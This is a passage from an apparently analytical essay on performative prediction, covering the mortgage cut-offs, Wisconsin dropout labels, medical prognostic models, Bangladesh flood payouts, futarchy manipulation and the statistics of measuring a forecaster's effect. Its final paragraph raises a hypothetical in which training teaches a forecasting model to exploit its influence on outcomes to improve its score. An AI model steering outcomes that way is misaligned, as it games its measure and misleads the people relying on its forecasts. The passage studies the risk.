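Bubb and Kaufman's best evidence may be that the cut-offs persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had shut down, so private buyers can't have been the only reason for them. But securitization could still have made some lenders careless. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, also included loans that banks had kept and still found an effect on low-documentation loans to risky borrowers. They attributed it to both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

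The cause is still in dispute, but both sides agree that lenders checked borrowers with scores just below 620 more closely than those just above, and that loans to the lower-scoring group defaulted less often.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a model that scored public middle school students on their chance of finishing high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of their students with a green, yellow or red label beside each name for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

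Software assigned the labels by a fixed rule. The model gave each student a probability of graduating and a margin of error, which was nearly always about 0.03. A student was labeled red if the probability plus the margin was below 0.785, green if the probability minus the margin was above 0.785, and yellow otherwise. In practice, students with a probability below about 0.755 were labeled red.

Schools decided how to respond to the labels. The state recommended that they attend to students labelled red first but didn't require it, and staff had to log on to a website to see the labels. About two-thirds of districts did so regularly. A student might receive counselling, tutoring or no help.

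Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared students with scores within 0.01 of a cut-off, in districts that used the website at least once a year. These students differed only in the colour of their label.

| Change of label | Students compared | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
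| Yellow to red | 1,888 | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Green to yellow | 2,746 | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The state hoped its warnings would be self-defeating, and both estimates are in that direction. The first would be a large effect, about the size of the gap in graduation rates between a below-average school and a good one, but the data are also consistent with no effect. An earlier trial by the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use a warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed.

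The model ranked students fairly well. Nearly 97% of students labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow and under 70% of those labelled red. But its predicted probabilities of graduating were much too low, especially for White students. White students with a score of about 0.35 and other students with a score of about 0.6 both graduated roughly 80% of the time, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have helped the White students first. Help from schools is unlikely to have raised graduation rates enough to explain errors this large, because the labels had only small effects near the cut-offs.

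Perdomo and colleagues doubt that the state needed individual scores. They calculate that choosing students by the characteristics of their school and district would have improved graduation at least as much. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

Retraining was slow because the developers had to wait for each group of students to reach graduation age. They trained the 2020–21 model for eighth-graders on students who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Scores began in 2013–14, so three of those five year groups had already received warnings. Every student eventually has an outcome, unlike a refused borrower, but the warnings may have changed it. If tutoring helped many red students graduate, a later model would be too optimistic about similar students, and they might lose the tutoring. The effect is different in lending, where a harmful interest rate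 makes the next score look right.

### Comparing lenders with schools

The 620 cut-off had a much clearer effect than Wisconsin's labels, but this doesn't show that automated responses are stronger than human ones. Human reviewers also responded to low credit scores. Keys and colleagues also had data on over a million loans and could count approvals directly. In Wisconsin, the researchers saw only who graduated, so they couldn't tell whether staff ignored the labels or acted on them without success. A fairer comparison would send the same score to software in some places and to people in others.

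The Wisconsin study shows that assigning labels automatically doesn't guarantee any particular response. The software applied its cut-offs without exception, but even with years of statewide data, researchers couldn't be sure that a red label changed anything.

According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what the schools did. This makes it hard to know how often staff overruled the scores. Login records can't settle the question, because a counsellor may open the list and disregard it. The same paper cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) that building social goals into a prediction can backfire, because officials who don't share those goals may ignore the prediction altogether.

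The mortgage figures can be used to estimate roughly how often reviewers approved flagged applications. If equal numbers of people applied on either side of 620, lenders approved about half as many low-documentation loans just below that score as just above it. The extra review therefore stopped many loans, but a score below 620 did not mean automatic refusal. This estimate covers only loans that lenders later sold, and some borrowers below 620 may not have applied.

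A high rate of agreement between reviewers and a model would also be hard to interpret. Reviewers may approve its recommendations without thinking, or they may check each one and find that it is right.

### Accurate medical forecasts that cause harm

Some hospitals also tie treatment to a score. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed with their radiotherapy example how such a policy can hurt the patients it excludes, and they worked out when that harm would go unnoticed.

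They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC). For survival, this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favorable forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The result requires three conditions. Before adopting the model, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients on one side of a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment harms no group and the hospital reserves it for patients with the best predicted outcomes, the AUC can't fall, even if patients die because they weren't treated.

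Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Six months later, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second are alive. A model predicts these survival rates correctly, so the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 30 of the next 100 such patients survive six months.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
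|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A model can look better even though twenty more patients die, and a model that helps patients can look worse. If doctors give an effective drug to the patients at highest risk of a heart attack, those patients' results move closer to those of lower-risk patients and the AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

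In the radiotherapy example, comparing the predicted probabilities with outcomes would reveal an error, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survived. But the usual response to such an error is to retrain the model. The retrained model would predict 30%, which would be correct as long as the hospital withheld treatment, so the comparison would no longer reveal an error.

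van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend testing the policy as well as the forecast. The best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen groups of caregivers and not to others, then compares how their patients fare. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance.

The proof and simulations cover only simple cases, so they don't show how often real models cause this kind of harm. The strict-threshold model also leaves out the fact that doctors may treat a patient anyway if they suspect the forecast is wrong.

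A strict threshold can also keep a hospital from noticing medical progress, just as a lender can't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%. That might exclude patients who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of these patients, the hospital's records wouldn't show it, because none of them would have received the treatment.

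*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests retraining models with less weight on outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. There will be such patients only if doctors sometimes overrule the model. Doctors may also do so mainly for patients who seem stronger than their scores indicate, and those patients' survival would exaggerate how much treatment could help the rest.

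## Payments and votes triggered by weather forecasts and market odds

Lenders and hospitals use scores to decide who gets a loan or a treatment. Some aid agencies pay out sooner by agreeing in advance to give people money if a flood or drought forecast passes a threshold. A few online organisations let traders' forecasts determine what they do.

### The Bangladesh flood release of July 2020

Disaster aid usually arrives late. Cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reached Bangladeshi households 100 days after the 2019 flood peaked, according to *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026). In 2020 CERF committed up to $80 million to test earlier payments for droughts in four African countries, cholera in sub-Saharan Africa and floods in Bangladesh.

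The Bangladesh plan, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), tied about $5.3 million to forecasts for one gauging station on the Jamuna River. The readiness threshold was a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, which happens about once every five years. The forecast could come from GloFAS, a global flood forecasting system, or from Bangladesh's national flood centre. This released the money, but agencies could spend it only on preparations. They could spend the rest once the national centre's five-day forecast put the water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Without that second forecast, they had to return what was left.

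| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | The UN approves the plan |
| 4 July | The ten-day forecast passes the readiness threshold |
| 11 July | The five-day forecast passes the action threshold |
| 14 July | The World Food Programme (WFP) pays more than half of the households |
| 17 July | Forecast peak at the gauging station |
| 22 July | Most common date of the peak in the villages |
| 30 July | WFP sends the last payments |

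CERF wanted the money to flow "as automatically as possible", so it approved the projects in advance and allowed no changes after a warning. People still carried out the rule, with a team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checking the forecasts twice a day and alerting the agencies by email and WhatsApp. A UN spokesman quoted in Lokmat Times' *UN releases Bangladesh flood aid in record time* (2020) said the funds were available within four hours of the warning.

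Getting the cash to households was slower and less certain. WFP had to phone people to confirm their identity and check that their mobile payment accounts worked. It had planned to pay 55,500 households but paid only 23,434. Each received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food.

The UN used an updated version of the scheme again in July 2024, four days before a flood. According to ReliefWeb, it covered more people than any earlier scheme of its kind for a sudden disaster.

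### What the payments changed

Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment with 2,235 from the same lists that it had excluded. The excluded households had no working account with bKash, the payment company WFP used. Interviewers phoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. The figures below adjust for differences between households.

| Outcome | Excluded | Selected |
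|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals on the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last result is the most striking but the least certain, because it comes from a smaller survey that asked people to recall events from five months earlier. By the time of that survey, the two groups no longer differed in children's meals or life satisfaction, though adults in the selected households were eating better.

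The study wasn't a randomised experiment. The groups looked very similar, but the selected households were slightly better educated, and the researchers had no data on incomes or assets before the flood. They also couldn't separate the effect of the cash from that of the warning it implied. A household that unexpectedly receives flood money may move its goats even without spending any of it.

The study also didn't include households that received the same cash just after the flood, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The abstract of an earlier version, *The importance of being early*, reported that acting one day earlier near the peak improved welfare. The 2026 paper found small gains per day in children's meals and life satisfaction, but neither remained significant after a correction for testing eight outcomes, and the paper calls this result exploratory.

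### Events a payment can and cannot move

The payments had no effect on the rain or the river, so a forecaster predicting the water level could ignore the trigger, just as British weather forecasters can ignore the Cold Weather Payment.

A forecaster predicting hunger would have had to account for the payments. Without them, the correct forecast would have been that an adult would go a day without food in 29% of these households. With them, it would have been 11%, so a forecast of 29% that released the money would have been self-defeating. If the scheme had been otherwise unchanged but had paid whenever the hunger forecast reached 20%, no forecast would have been correct, as with the capital trigger earlier. Any forecast of 20% or more would have released the money and lowered the rate to 11%, while any lower forecast would have withheld it and left the rate at 29%.

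The Bangladesh plan used river forecasts to determine when to pay. The agencies chose where to pay partly by estimating how much of the population a flood would affect and what share of household assets it would damage. Payments can reduce damage to assets, and Pople and colleagues found slightly lower losses among the selected households.

However, the scheme would have barely affected the accuracy of a forecast for the whole area. It reached about 3% of the population, so an 18-point fall in hunger among recipients would lower the area's rate by only about half a point. A forecast for recipients alone would have been off by 18 points.

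### False alarms and missed floods

In tests at another station on the river, the national centre's five-day forecast had predicted 67% of floods, and 29% of its warnings had been false alarms. Those figures are for the ordinary danger level, so they may not hold for the plan's higher threshold.

The plan's designers also applied the thresholds to records since 1987. GloFAS forecasts would have passed the readiness threshold five times, but the river reached the action level after only two of those warnings. The river also reached that level three times without a readiness warning. A lower threshold would have predicted more floods but also produced more false alarms.

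The timing of approval mattered too. On 24 June 2020, a GloFAS forecast triggered a smaller scheme run by the Bangladesh Red Crescent (2020), which had a stricter threshold of 115,000 cubic metres a second. The same forecast would probably have passed the UN's readiness threshold, but the UN didn't approve its plan until two days later.

Pople and colleagues point out that money paid after a false alarm isn't wasted, because it still goes to poor households. The greater danger is that a false alarm uses up money needed for a real flood. CERF guaranteed only one automatic payout in Bangladesh over two years, so people hit by a later flood could have been left waiting for ordinary aid.

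### Hanson's decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *futarchy*, in which people vote on their goals and speculators bet on how to achieve them. His *Futarchy Details* describes the basic method. An organisation chooses a measure of success, then opens two markets, one to forecast the measure if a proposal is adopted and the other to forecast it if the proposal is rejected. The organisation takes the option with the better forecast and cancels the trades in the other market. These market forecasts resemble the conditional forecasts that Boeken and colleagues recommend, except that they determine which option the organisation takes.

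MetaDAO has used a version of this since November 2023. It is a *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO), an online group in which software controls the funds and members hold a tradable token, in this case META. It measures success by the token's price.

Each proposal includes an instruction for the software, such as a payment. Traders deposit META or dollar-linked tokens and receive a "pass" and a "fail" version of each, which they can trade. According to Delphi Digital, the proposal passes if, after three days, META's average price in the pass market is at least 3% higher than in the fail market. The software then carries out the instruction, and traders can exchange their pass tokens for real ones, while the fail tokens become worthless. If the proposal fails, the software does not carry out the instruction, and only the fail tokens can be exchanged.

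CoinDesk (2025) reports that MetaDAO hired Hanson as an adviser, for tokens worth about $24,000, because traders priced META higher with him than without him.

Averaging prices over three days makes it expensive to change the result with a brief push. For example, suppose META trades at $1.00 in both markets. A trader who wants the proposal to pass must hold the pass price at $1.03 for all three days, or at $1.09 for one. According to Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview*, the software also limits how fast the price used in the average can move, so a sudden jump counts for less. But the first day's prices count as much as the last day's, even if traders have barely had time to read the proposal.

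The markets are small. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counted 62 decisions by nine organisations on MetaDAO's platform. Since May 2024, the decisions had attracted an average of 246 trades of about $219 each, or roughly $54,000 per decision.

### How an accurate trader can gain from a worse decision

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that a fully informed trader in a decision market may profit by causing the organisation to choose a worse option, even if the trader does not care which option wins.

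Suppose a company will launch product A or product B, whichever has the higher market price for a contract that pays $1 if the product meets its sales target. It will cancel all trades in the other product. In this invented example, the contracts cost $0.70 for A and $0.40 for B. A trader knows that A's price is right but that B's true chance of success is 60%. Buying B contracts until they cost $0.60 would be profitable only if the company launched B, so the trader also sells A contracts until their price falls to $0.55. The company then launches B, with its 60% chance of success, instead of A, with its 70% chance. The trader expects to profit on B and loses nothing on A because the company cancels those trades.

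Other traders who know that A is worth $0.70 can buy it and push the price back up. The trick therefore works best when few people are well informed or when the trader acts just before the deadline.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises a remedy by Chen and colleagues (2014). The organisation must give every option some chance of being selected, whatever the forecasts, and pay more for accurate forecasts about options it was unlikely to select. In the example, the trader would then lose money on average from the false price for A. But the company must sometimes launch the product it expects to do worse.

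Random choice could also help separate the effects of passing a proposal from what its passing would reveal about other conditions. A price conditional on the proposal passing reflects both. If a company approves expansion plans only in good times, its shares will look more valuable in the pass market even if expansion adds nothing to their value. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that such errors would be the normal result of futarchy, and that adding enough randomness to remove them would destroy its usefulness for making decisions. A partial answer is to follow the market most of the time but cancel those trades, and to settle trades only when the organisation decides at random. This protects the forecasts but makes some decisions arbitrary.

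### Buying a decision

A trader can sway a decision more cheaply when other traders have less money ready to bet. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* describes a shortage of such money in the proposal markets as one of MetaDAO's main problems.

In theory, someone could profit by buying tokens to get a harmful proposal approved. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of a consultant who asks a DAO for $1 million for useless work. The DAO's token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. Approval requires the token to trade 2% higher in the market for the proposal passing than in the market for it failing, so the consultant must hold the pass price at $1.02, losing $0.04 on every token bought. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the consultant loses $400,000 on them but collects the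 $1 million, for a profit of $600,000. Opponents would have to sell more than 25 million tokens to make the scheme unprofitable. If the proposal fails, the trades are void and the consultant loses little more than the cost of submitting it.

A commenter replied that the danger is more theoretical than practical. Holders would value the token much less if the proposal passed, because approving one bad payment would lead them to expect more. If that value were $0.93 instead of $0.98, opponents would need to sell only about 11 million tokens, and more of them would want to. The original poster answered that one approval doesn't change the rule for the next proposal, so it needn't lead to further losses.

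Another example in the post involves no price manipulation. A supplier asks for $500,000 for a service worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its support if refused. The threat lowers the token's value in the fail market from $1.00 to $0.965. The token's value in the pass market is $0.99, more than 2% higher, so the supplier gets the money. Both forecasts are accurate, because the threat has made refusal worse.

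### Who can move the forecast, and who gains

Someone would have to change the output of GloFAS or the national flood centre to trigger a false flood payment. The national centre belongs to the government whose citizens receive the aid, which gives it some reason to exaggerate. But river gauge readings would show within a week that a five-day forecast was false, and the 2020 forecasts closely matched the measured water levels. Releasing the money also doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because it doesn't affect the river.

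Anyone with enough money can move the forecasts in an open decision market, including a person who wrote the proposal and would collect the payment. The cost depends on how many others will bet against that person. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that much of the evidence for these markets' accuracy comes from markets that strictly limited how much each person could bet. With larger stakes, wealthy traders may keep a price from reflecting the evidence for some time.

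Traders can sometimes manipulate the outcome instead of the forecast. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders with very short-term bets on an asset's price bought or sold the asset just before settlement to push its price to the side that paid them. They gained at the expense of other bettors, and their trades made the asset's price less informative.

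## How speed and fixed rules make a forecaster's effect measurable

A trader who pushes a price just before settlement knows what the push is meant to do. A forecaster may influence events without knowing it, and can find out only by comparing what happens after different forecasts. Automatic responses could make this comparison much easier. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine consumer responds to the same forecast in the same way each time.
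2. The effect on the outcome arrives soon.
3. Forecasts vary enough, among otherwise similar cases, to allow a comparison.
4. Little else that affects the outcome changes in the meantime.

If all four hold, anyone with the forecasts and outcomes can estimate the effect from relatively few cases. There is an effect to measure only if the response changes the outcome being forecast. The Cold Weather Payment doesn't change the weather, so years of records would only give a more precise estimate of zero effect.

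### How many cases the comparison needs

Suppose a forecaster publishes a high forecast for some cases and a low one for others, chosen at random, and compares how often the event happens. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with the usual 5% test of significance, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average probability of the event and *d* is the difference the forecast makes. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the event happens about half the time and the forecast changes its probability by ten percentage points, *n* is 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 392.

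A less reliable consumer makes the average difference smaller, and *d* is squared, so the number of cases rises quickly:

| Share of forecasts the consumer acts on | Average change in the outcome | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 points | 392 |
| Half | 5 points | 1,568 |
| A quarter | 2.5 points | 6,272 |
| One in ten | 1 point | 39,200 |

The forecaster can't safely avoid this problem by looking only at cases where the consumer acted, because the consumer may have chosen those cases for reasons that also affect the outcome. A standard correction divides the average effect by the share of cases where the consumer acted because of the forecast. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) applies such a correction to a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, where many customer service agents with access to an AI assistant didn't use it. The estimated effects of using the assistant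 were about four times the effects of having access to it. But dividing by the share also enlarges the margin of error, so the forecaster still needs about as many cases as it would without the correction.

A rare response is much easier to measure if the forecaster can predict where it will occur. Suppose a downgrade leads to a collateral call in only one contract in ten, because the other contracts involve too little exposure. A rating agency that knew every exposure could compare only the contracts where a downgrade would lead to a call, and would again need 392 per group, rather than the 39,200 it would need without that knowledge.

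Thresholds also make the effect easier to measure, because they concentrate it. In the loan example, a score of 0.21 instead of 0.19 raises the chance of default from 18% to 25%, and detecting that difference takes about 540 applicants per group. If the bank instead raised its interest rate evenly between scores of 0.10 and 0.30, the same 0.02 change in score might raise the chance of default by only 0.7 percentage points, which would take about 54,000 applicants per group to detect. To use the threshold this way, the forecaster has to vary its scores near it.

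### What a short delay saves

A comparison takes as long as collecting the cases plus waiting for the last outcome. A large lender might receive 784 applications, enough for two groups of 392, in a few days and then wait two years to see who defaults. A forecast that moves share prices might show its effect in five minutes, but a fast response helps little if forecasts are rare. At one forecast a month, collecting 784 cases would take 65 years, even if trading programs reacted within milliseconds, as they do to official statistics.

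Delay matters more when each trial depends on the result of the last. Ten rounds of publishing, waiting and revising would take at least 20 years with the loans, but with the share prices the waiting could total less than an hour.

A short delay can also reduce the number of cases, because less else happens in the meantime. For an outcome such as a price, the number per group is about

n = 2 × 7.84 × (typical unrelated movement ÷ effect)²

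The study of the false United Airlines story gives a rough idea of how much a share price moves for unrelated reasons. Its estimate of the share price had a typical error of 1.3% over 15 minutes, growing with the square root of time. If a forecast moved such a share by 1.3% within 15 minutes, the forecaster would need about 16 cases per group to detect the effect. If the same effect took a full trading day to appear, the forecaster would need about 410 per group.

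These formulas assume the forecaster doesn't change its model during the trial. If it keeps retraining, its updates alter the data it learns from. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, developed what they believe are the first confidence intervals and significance tests for this situation.

Detecting an effect is also much easier than finding the best way to forecast while accounting for it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that searching for the best model is extremely slow if the forecaster assumes nothing about the form of the response. At the rate they give, halving the error of a model with nine adjustable parameters would take about a thousand times as many cases. If the forecaster had a good description of how people or machines respond, halving the error would take about four times as many.

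### A forecast that hides its own effect

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster varies its forecasts at random. Most scoring models always give the same score for the same inputs, which can make the effect of their forecasts impossible to measure.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model forecasts a four-point risk of default for each payment a borrower has missed. A borrower with five missed payments gets a forecast of 20%. Records show that 20% of such borrowers default, and that the forecasts are equally accurate for everyone else. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly:

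| Explanation | Risk after the usual forecast of 20% | Risk if the forecast were 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Each missed payment adds four points, and the forecast has no effect | 20% | 20% |
| Each missed payment adds two points, and half the forecast is added to that | 20% | 15% |
| The risk depends only on the forecast | 20% | 10% |

The explanations differ only on what would happen if a borrower with five missed payments received a different forecast. No such borrower ever has, so more records of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

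An effect is *identifiable* if enough data of the kind available would determine it uniquely. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that a forecast's effect is not identifiable when the inputs fully determine the forecast, unless the analyst can assume more about how the inputs and the forecast affect the outcome.

Statisticians call the missing condition *overlap*, which means that similar cases must have some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more about each case makes it easier to rule out hidden causes, but also makes the treatment more predictable and so reduces overlap. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) gives the example of online advertising, where, for many detailed profiles, users either always or never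 receive a particular ad.

A forecaster's effect is therefore easier to measure when the system that uses the forecast is deterministic, but harder to measure when the forecaster is. If the bank's software always charges 14% at a score of 0.21, a change in the score has its full effect every time. If the scoring model always gives 0.21 to applicants with the same history, nobody can observe how a lower score would have affected them.

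Even if a forecaster never randomizes its forecasts, their effect can be measured if the consumer sometimes acts at random. If the bank gave some randomly chosen applicants the lower rate, it could measure the effect of the higher one, provided that it recorded each offer and the score affected defaults only through the rate. A loan officer's exceptions would be less useful, since the officer probably makes them for applicants who seem more reliable.

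### How the effect can become visible

The simplest remedy is to add randomness to the forecasts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes publishing randomly chosen predictions and comparing the outcomes with a standard statistical test. Comparing outcomes after ordinary predictions isn't enough, because a model's or expert's predictions already depend on the facts of each case.

A forecaster that relies on randomness alone can learn only about the effects of forecasts within the range of that randomness. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang show that past data can reveal the effect of a new model's forecasts as long as the old model had some chance of giving the same forecasts to the same people. If the old scores varied by no more than two points, the analyst would need further assumptions to estimate the effect of a ten-point change. Some systems already add noise to their predictions to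 protect privacy, but lenders have good reason not to, because random scores would lead to random interest rates, which regulation restricts.

Some forecasters' predictions vary without anyone planning an experiment. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that generative AI models produce their output partly at random, and that many online services constantly run experiments. If a language model answers the same question with 18% once and 22% another time, the difference could serve as a small experiment. An analyst who pooled different questions would still have to adjust for some questions having both higher forecasts and events that happen more often.

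An analyst can also measure a forecast's effect without any randomness if the forecasting model is more complex than the direct relationship between the inputs and the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang call such a model *overparameterised*. Suppose that missed payments directly raise the risk of default in a straight line, but the model's forecast adds 0.2 × (missed payments)² to a straight line. If actual defaults curve upwards by 0.1 × (missed payments)², the curve must come from the forecast, so each extra point of forecast adds half a point of risk. The proof requires that the direct effect and the forecast's effect add together, that the forecast's effect is a straight line, and that the analyst knows what shapes the direct relationship could take. If missed payments themselves have a curved effect, the method will wrongly attribute it to the forecast.

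Forecasts that come in steps offer a third way to measure the effect. If a model labels people "high risk" or "low risk", the label changes abruptly at a cutoff, while people's circumstances vary gradually across it. A sudden change in outcomes at the cutoff suggests that the label caused it. This comparison is reliable only near the cutoff, unless the analyst again assumes that the label and the circumstances have separate effects that add together. With that assumption, the analyst can estimate the effect for everyone.

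### A test on census data

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang tested these ideas on American census records. They trained a model to predict income from characteristics such as age, education and occupation, and then generated artificial outcomes using an effect they had chosen themselves:

outcome = part due to characteristics + α × forecast + random noise

They trained a second model on 200,000 of these cases to predict the outcome from both the characteristics and the forecast. Then they tested it on cases where a very different model had made the forecasts.

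When the original forecasts came from a simple linear model, the second model attributed the entire outcome to the forecast. It made large errors on the new cases, even when the true effect was weak, and would have done better without the forecasts as an input. Adding random noise to the original forecasts, rounding them, or using a more complex forecasting model made the second model about as accurate as one trained directly on data from the new forecaster.

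A little noise was enough partly because there was so much data. By the usual regression formula, if the noise in the forecasts is a tenth as large as the noise in the outcomes, the standard error of the estimate of α is about 0.02 with 200,000 cases. With 2,000 cases it is about 0.22, nearly half the true value of 0.5 used in that test. In another test, with 5,000 cases, errors grew as the new forecasts moved further from the old ones. The researchers therefore recommend changing a model gradually instead of relying on predictions about a very different one.

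The artificial effect in the test had the form that the method assumes, so the test can't show how often real effects have that form. The method also needs a record of every forecast, which standard research datasets seldom include.

### Using a cut-off in the consumer's rule

The proof about stepped forecasts covers jumps in what the forecaster publishes. It doesn't cover a smoothly varying score that a consumer compares with a cut-off, but a similar method would probably work there. Comparing applicants just below and just above 0.20 would reveal the effect of the higher rate, even if the scoring model were deterministic.

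If this inference is right, a trigger can supply the variation that a deterministic forecaster lacks. This would work only if the analyst knew or discovered the cut-off and nothing else changed there. The result would apply only to people near the cut-off.

Researchers used such comparisons to study the 620 cut-off in mortgages and Wisconsin's dropout labels. The mortgage dispute shows that the cause of a clear jump in defaults can remain uncertain, because a lender may change several things at the same score. This uncertainty matters to someone trying to explain the crisis, but a forecaster that wanted to know only its own total effect could ignore it.

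### Measuring performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure how much a firm can change people's behaviour or circumstances by changing its predictions:

performative power = the largest average change in outcomes that the firm could cause by using a different model

If switching models would move 300 of a bank's 1,000 applicants across the 0.20 cut-off and change those applicants' chances of default by seven percentage points each, the average change across all 1,000 would be 2.1 points. The bank's performative power would be at least 0.021, and it could be higher because another model might have a larger effect. An experiment that tests any one change therefore gives a minimum for performative power.

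Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power also limits how much accuracy a firm can gain by steering outcomes. A firm with no such power can do no better than learn from existing data. A powerful firm may still gain nothing, because the changes it can cause may not make outcomes easier to predict.

They derived one minimum from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from second place to first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21%. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 17,000 showings in each position, which a search engine could collect quickly.

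*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of search rankings directly. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than 50%. Moving it down and adding ads or shopping boxes reduced clicks by 66%. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but the estimate was less precise because the volunteers used Bing less.

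These measurements are of people who were free to click on anything. Their response was measurable because it was large and quick, and the researchers could observe it thousands of times. So a forecaster doesn't need a machine consumer to measure its effect, although automation can provide the same advantages where people are slow or inconsistent.

Extrapolating from individual searches to a whole search engine also assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's. That is plausible for searches within a short period, but much less so in financial markets. In the earlier example of ten trading desks, raising the volatility forecast for one desk would make it sell about $215 million and lower the price by 0.43%. Raising it for all ten would lower the price by 4.3%, so an experiment on one desk would miss nine-tenths of the effect.

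### Competition, changing rules and other forecasters

In a market, traders may reduce or eliminate a forecast's effect by trading on it. If a forecast reliably pushed up a share price for a few minutes, some traders would sell during the rise and others would try to buy before publication, which would leave less of an effect to measure afterwards. This objection is weaker for contract clauses, because trading can't remove the extra interest that a company owes after a downgrade.

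Competition between lenders could protect borrowers in a similar way. An applicant who can refuse a 14% loan and get 9% elsewhere isn't much affected by the first bank's score. In a model by Hardt and colleagues, two firms are enough to reduce performative power to zero, because each has already lowered its entry requirement as far as it can without losing money. But the model assumes customers see the two services as perfect substitutes and always choose the better offer. If every lender uses the same score and cut-off, as many American mortgage lenders did, going elsewhere may not help.

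Consumers may also change their rules before the forecaster has learned much. At ten cases a day, collecting 784 cases takes about 78 days, so if a trading firm revises its program every three months, the estimate will be almost out of date when it is ready. Contract clauses can stay the same for years, but each one may take effect only once or twice. Effects are easiest to measure when a rule is stable and applies to many cases, and lending software is more likely to meet both conditions than a trading program or a bond contract.

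Competition can reduce each forecaster's effect. Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which people divide themselves evenly among several firms. With ten firms, one firm's new model affects only a tenth of the people. If a monopoly forecaster could move the average outcome by ten points, each of the ten could move it by one. Measuring a one-point effect in a random sample of the whole population would again take 39,200 cases per group. A forecaster that knew which people used its forecasts could avoid this problem by studying only them.

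The amount of dilution depends on the consumer's rule. One economist can hardly move the median of 90 payroll forecasts, but if a loan contract follows the lower of two credit ratings, either agency can raise the interest rate on its own. Dilution also disappears if the forecasters act together. Hardt and colleagues find that colluding firms regain the power of a monopoly. Ten services that rely on the same AI model might change their forecasts together without any agreement. Each service would then struggle to separate its own effect from the others', but the model's developer could vary all ten forecasts at once, needing only 392 cases per group.

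## When training teaches a forecaster to use its effect

A forecaster can learn to exploit its influence even if no one has measured that influence first. Training changes a model to improve its score, so it may also strengthen any influence that helps. This depends on whether influence improves the score, whether the training procedure can detect the improvement, and whether the trained model then uses its influence.

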